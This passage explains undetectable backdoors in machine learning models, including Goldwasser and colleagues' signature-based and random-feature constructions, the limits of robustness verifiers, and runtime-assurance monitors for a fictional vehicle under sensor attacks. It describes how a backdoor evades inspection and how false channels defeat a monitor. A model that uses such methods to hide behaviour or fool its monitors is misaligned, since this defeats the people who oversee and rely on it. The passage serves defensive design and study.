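Better scanners cannot solve the problem in general if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. In their example, a bank orders a system that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier $\tilde h$ but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application $x$ into a slightly different one $x'$ for which

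$$\tilde h(x')\neq\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

The first construction works for any classifier but assumes the client can only query it, not inspect its internals. The altered classifier behaves differently from the original only if the input carries a valid digital signature, hidden in details such as the last digits of the loan amount. Forging a signature without the key is infeasible, so the client cannot find any input on which the two differ. Seeing doctored inputs does not help anyone create new ones.

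The second construction withstands inspection by a client who has the complete network, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, but it covers a much narrower set of methods. The main result concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that draws its features at random and then learns their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a preliminary version for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. In both cases the company follows the agreed training method on true data and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who could efficiently recognise the tampering could also solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

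The proof for a client with full access does not cover deep networks in which every layer is trained, or policies trained by reinforcement learning. It also concerns a dishonest trainer, not false scenarios. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet this strict definition of undetectability, because existing statistical defences can find traces of them. This fits the TrojAI results, since most of the backdoors there came from altered training data or rewards.

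The theorem exposes a gap in the proofs that bound the learned parameters, because those proofs assume that the initial values and data order were chosen honestly. A buyer can close part of the gap by supplying the random numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the company used them as agreed. This works if the company provides only computing power, but not if it also designs the training. The signature-based backdoor can survive even further training.

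### Why a proof about one network is still possible

Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that no efficient verifier of robustness can be both sound and complete. If a training method produces classifiers whose outputs never change when the input changes slightly, an undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a classifier that looks the same but can be fooled near every input. An efficient, sound and complete verifier would certify the first classifier and reject the second, which would contradict the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable.

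Practical verifiers avoid the contradiction by being incomplete, which means they may return "not proved" even when the property is true. If a verifier does prove that no scene in a region makes the vehicle prefer a school to a drum, the proof depends only on the numbers in the file. It holds regardless of who chose those numbers or why, and a secret key cannot be used to get a false property proved.

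For the training methods in the theorem, an efficient and sound verifier must answer "not proved" for almost all honestly trained networks, at least when it checks for immunity to input changes as large as the backdoor needs. If it certified 10% of them as immune to small changes of this size, it would reveal the backdoor after a few attempts, because it would certify none of the backdoored networks.

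The buyer can avoid this problem by choosing a narrower region or a property that the backdoor does not affect. If the network is small, the verifier can check every case, since cryptographic hardness only becomes an obstacle as problems grow. An exhaustive check of the vehicle with three parameters would find anything hidden in its policy. The buyer can also ask for a network that the supplier designed and trained to be easy to verify. If the supplier cannot deliver a proof with it, the buyer can refuse the network without showing that it contains a backdoor.

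### A rule outside the learned policy

A vehicle can also carry a separate rule that overrides the policy. For example, a short program can check the vehicle's position and course against a list of protected sites, then take control and turn the vehicle away if it comes too close to one. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It combines an untrusted controller, in this case the learned policy, with a simple fallback that engineers have verified and a monitor that switches between them. Nobody has to verify the learned policy, and false training scenarios cannot change the rule.

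The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. If the vehicle needs 60 metres to turn away, a monitor that waits until 40 metres is too late. The fallback also needs its own safety proof, because turning away from a school could send the vehicle into the house next door.

All of this assumes that the monitor knows where the vehicle is. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, worked out what happens if an attacker controls some of its sensors. The analysis describes the system by a state $z$ that changes linearly from step to step through a matrix $A$, while each row of a matrix $C$ describes one sensor channel. A further matrix $H$ picks out the part of the state on which safety depends. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of channels and $C_{\Gamma^c}$ the matrix without them. A monitor that intervenes only after the system has crossed a set threshold keeps it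 safe against $q$ false channels if and only if, for every $\Gamma$ with $2q$ channels,

$$C_{\Gamma^c}A^t z=0\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Hz=0 .$$

In words, after removing any $2q$ channels, the remaining ones must still determine whether the system is safe.

The number is $2q$ because the monitor does not know which channels are false. Suppose the vehicle has two sensors that each measure the distance to the nearest protected site. If one reports 50 metres and the other 500, the monitor cannot tell which is right. With a third sensor, it can identify one false reading because the other two agree. Tolerating $q$ false sensors of this simple kind requires $2q+1$ sensors in total. If a sensor that the attacker cannot influence measures the distance on its own, the monitor can tolerate all the others being false. In Al-Eryani's main example, a simulated mobile-phone network,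 a third trusted channel raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

Defining safety narrowly also helps a monitor tolerate false channels. With six cells and eight channels, the monitor tolerated one false channel if safety depended on the load in every cell, two if it depended on the load in one cell, and three if it depended only on the total load. The fictional vehicle's monitor likewise needs less information to decide whether a protected site lies ahead than to reconstruct the whole scene.

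If the condition fails, an attacker can create measurements that fit both a safe state and an unsafe one, and no amount of computation can tell the two states apart. In one simulated attack, a monitor that used the safe state never intervened, and the system reached almost 53 times its safe limit. A more cautious monitor intervened as soon as any state that fitted the measurements crossed the threshold, which kept the system at 58% of the limit. However, this caution lets the attacker trigger the fallback at will. An attacker could make the fictional vehicle abort every trip, but could not use false measurements to get it past the rule. Designers who care most about protected sites should accept this trade-off.

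The exact condition assumes noiseless sensors and an immediate response. With noise, even the cautious monitor has a small chance of failure, which its designers have to calculate. Al-Eryani also studied a model of a phone network, so the figures do not apply to vehicles. The argument about two indistinguishable explanations still applies, because any monitor that has to decide from measurements faces the same problem.

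The rule must also get its information from a source other than the policy. Al-Eryani proved that a monitor that reads only messages from the software it supervises cannot tolerate a single corrupted channel. If the vehicle's rule relied on the learned network to identify the object ahead, a backdoor that made the network misclassify a school as a drum would cause both the policy and the rule to fail.

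A monitor that uses a list of protected sites doesn't have to recognise them, but the list can be wrong. A rule that relied on the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike would have let the vehicle continue. A list also can't protect ambulances or people, because they move. The monitor has to recognise them, which usually requires a second learned network. That network should come from a different supplier and be trained on different data, because otherwise the same false scenarios could corrupt both the policy and the monitor.
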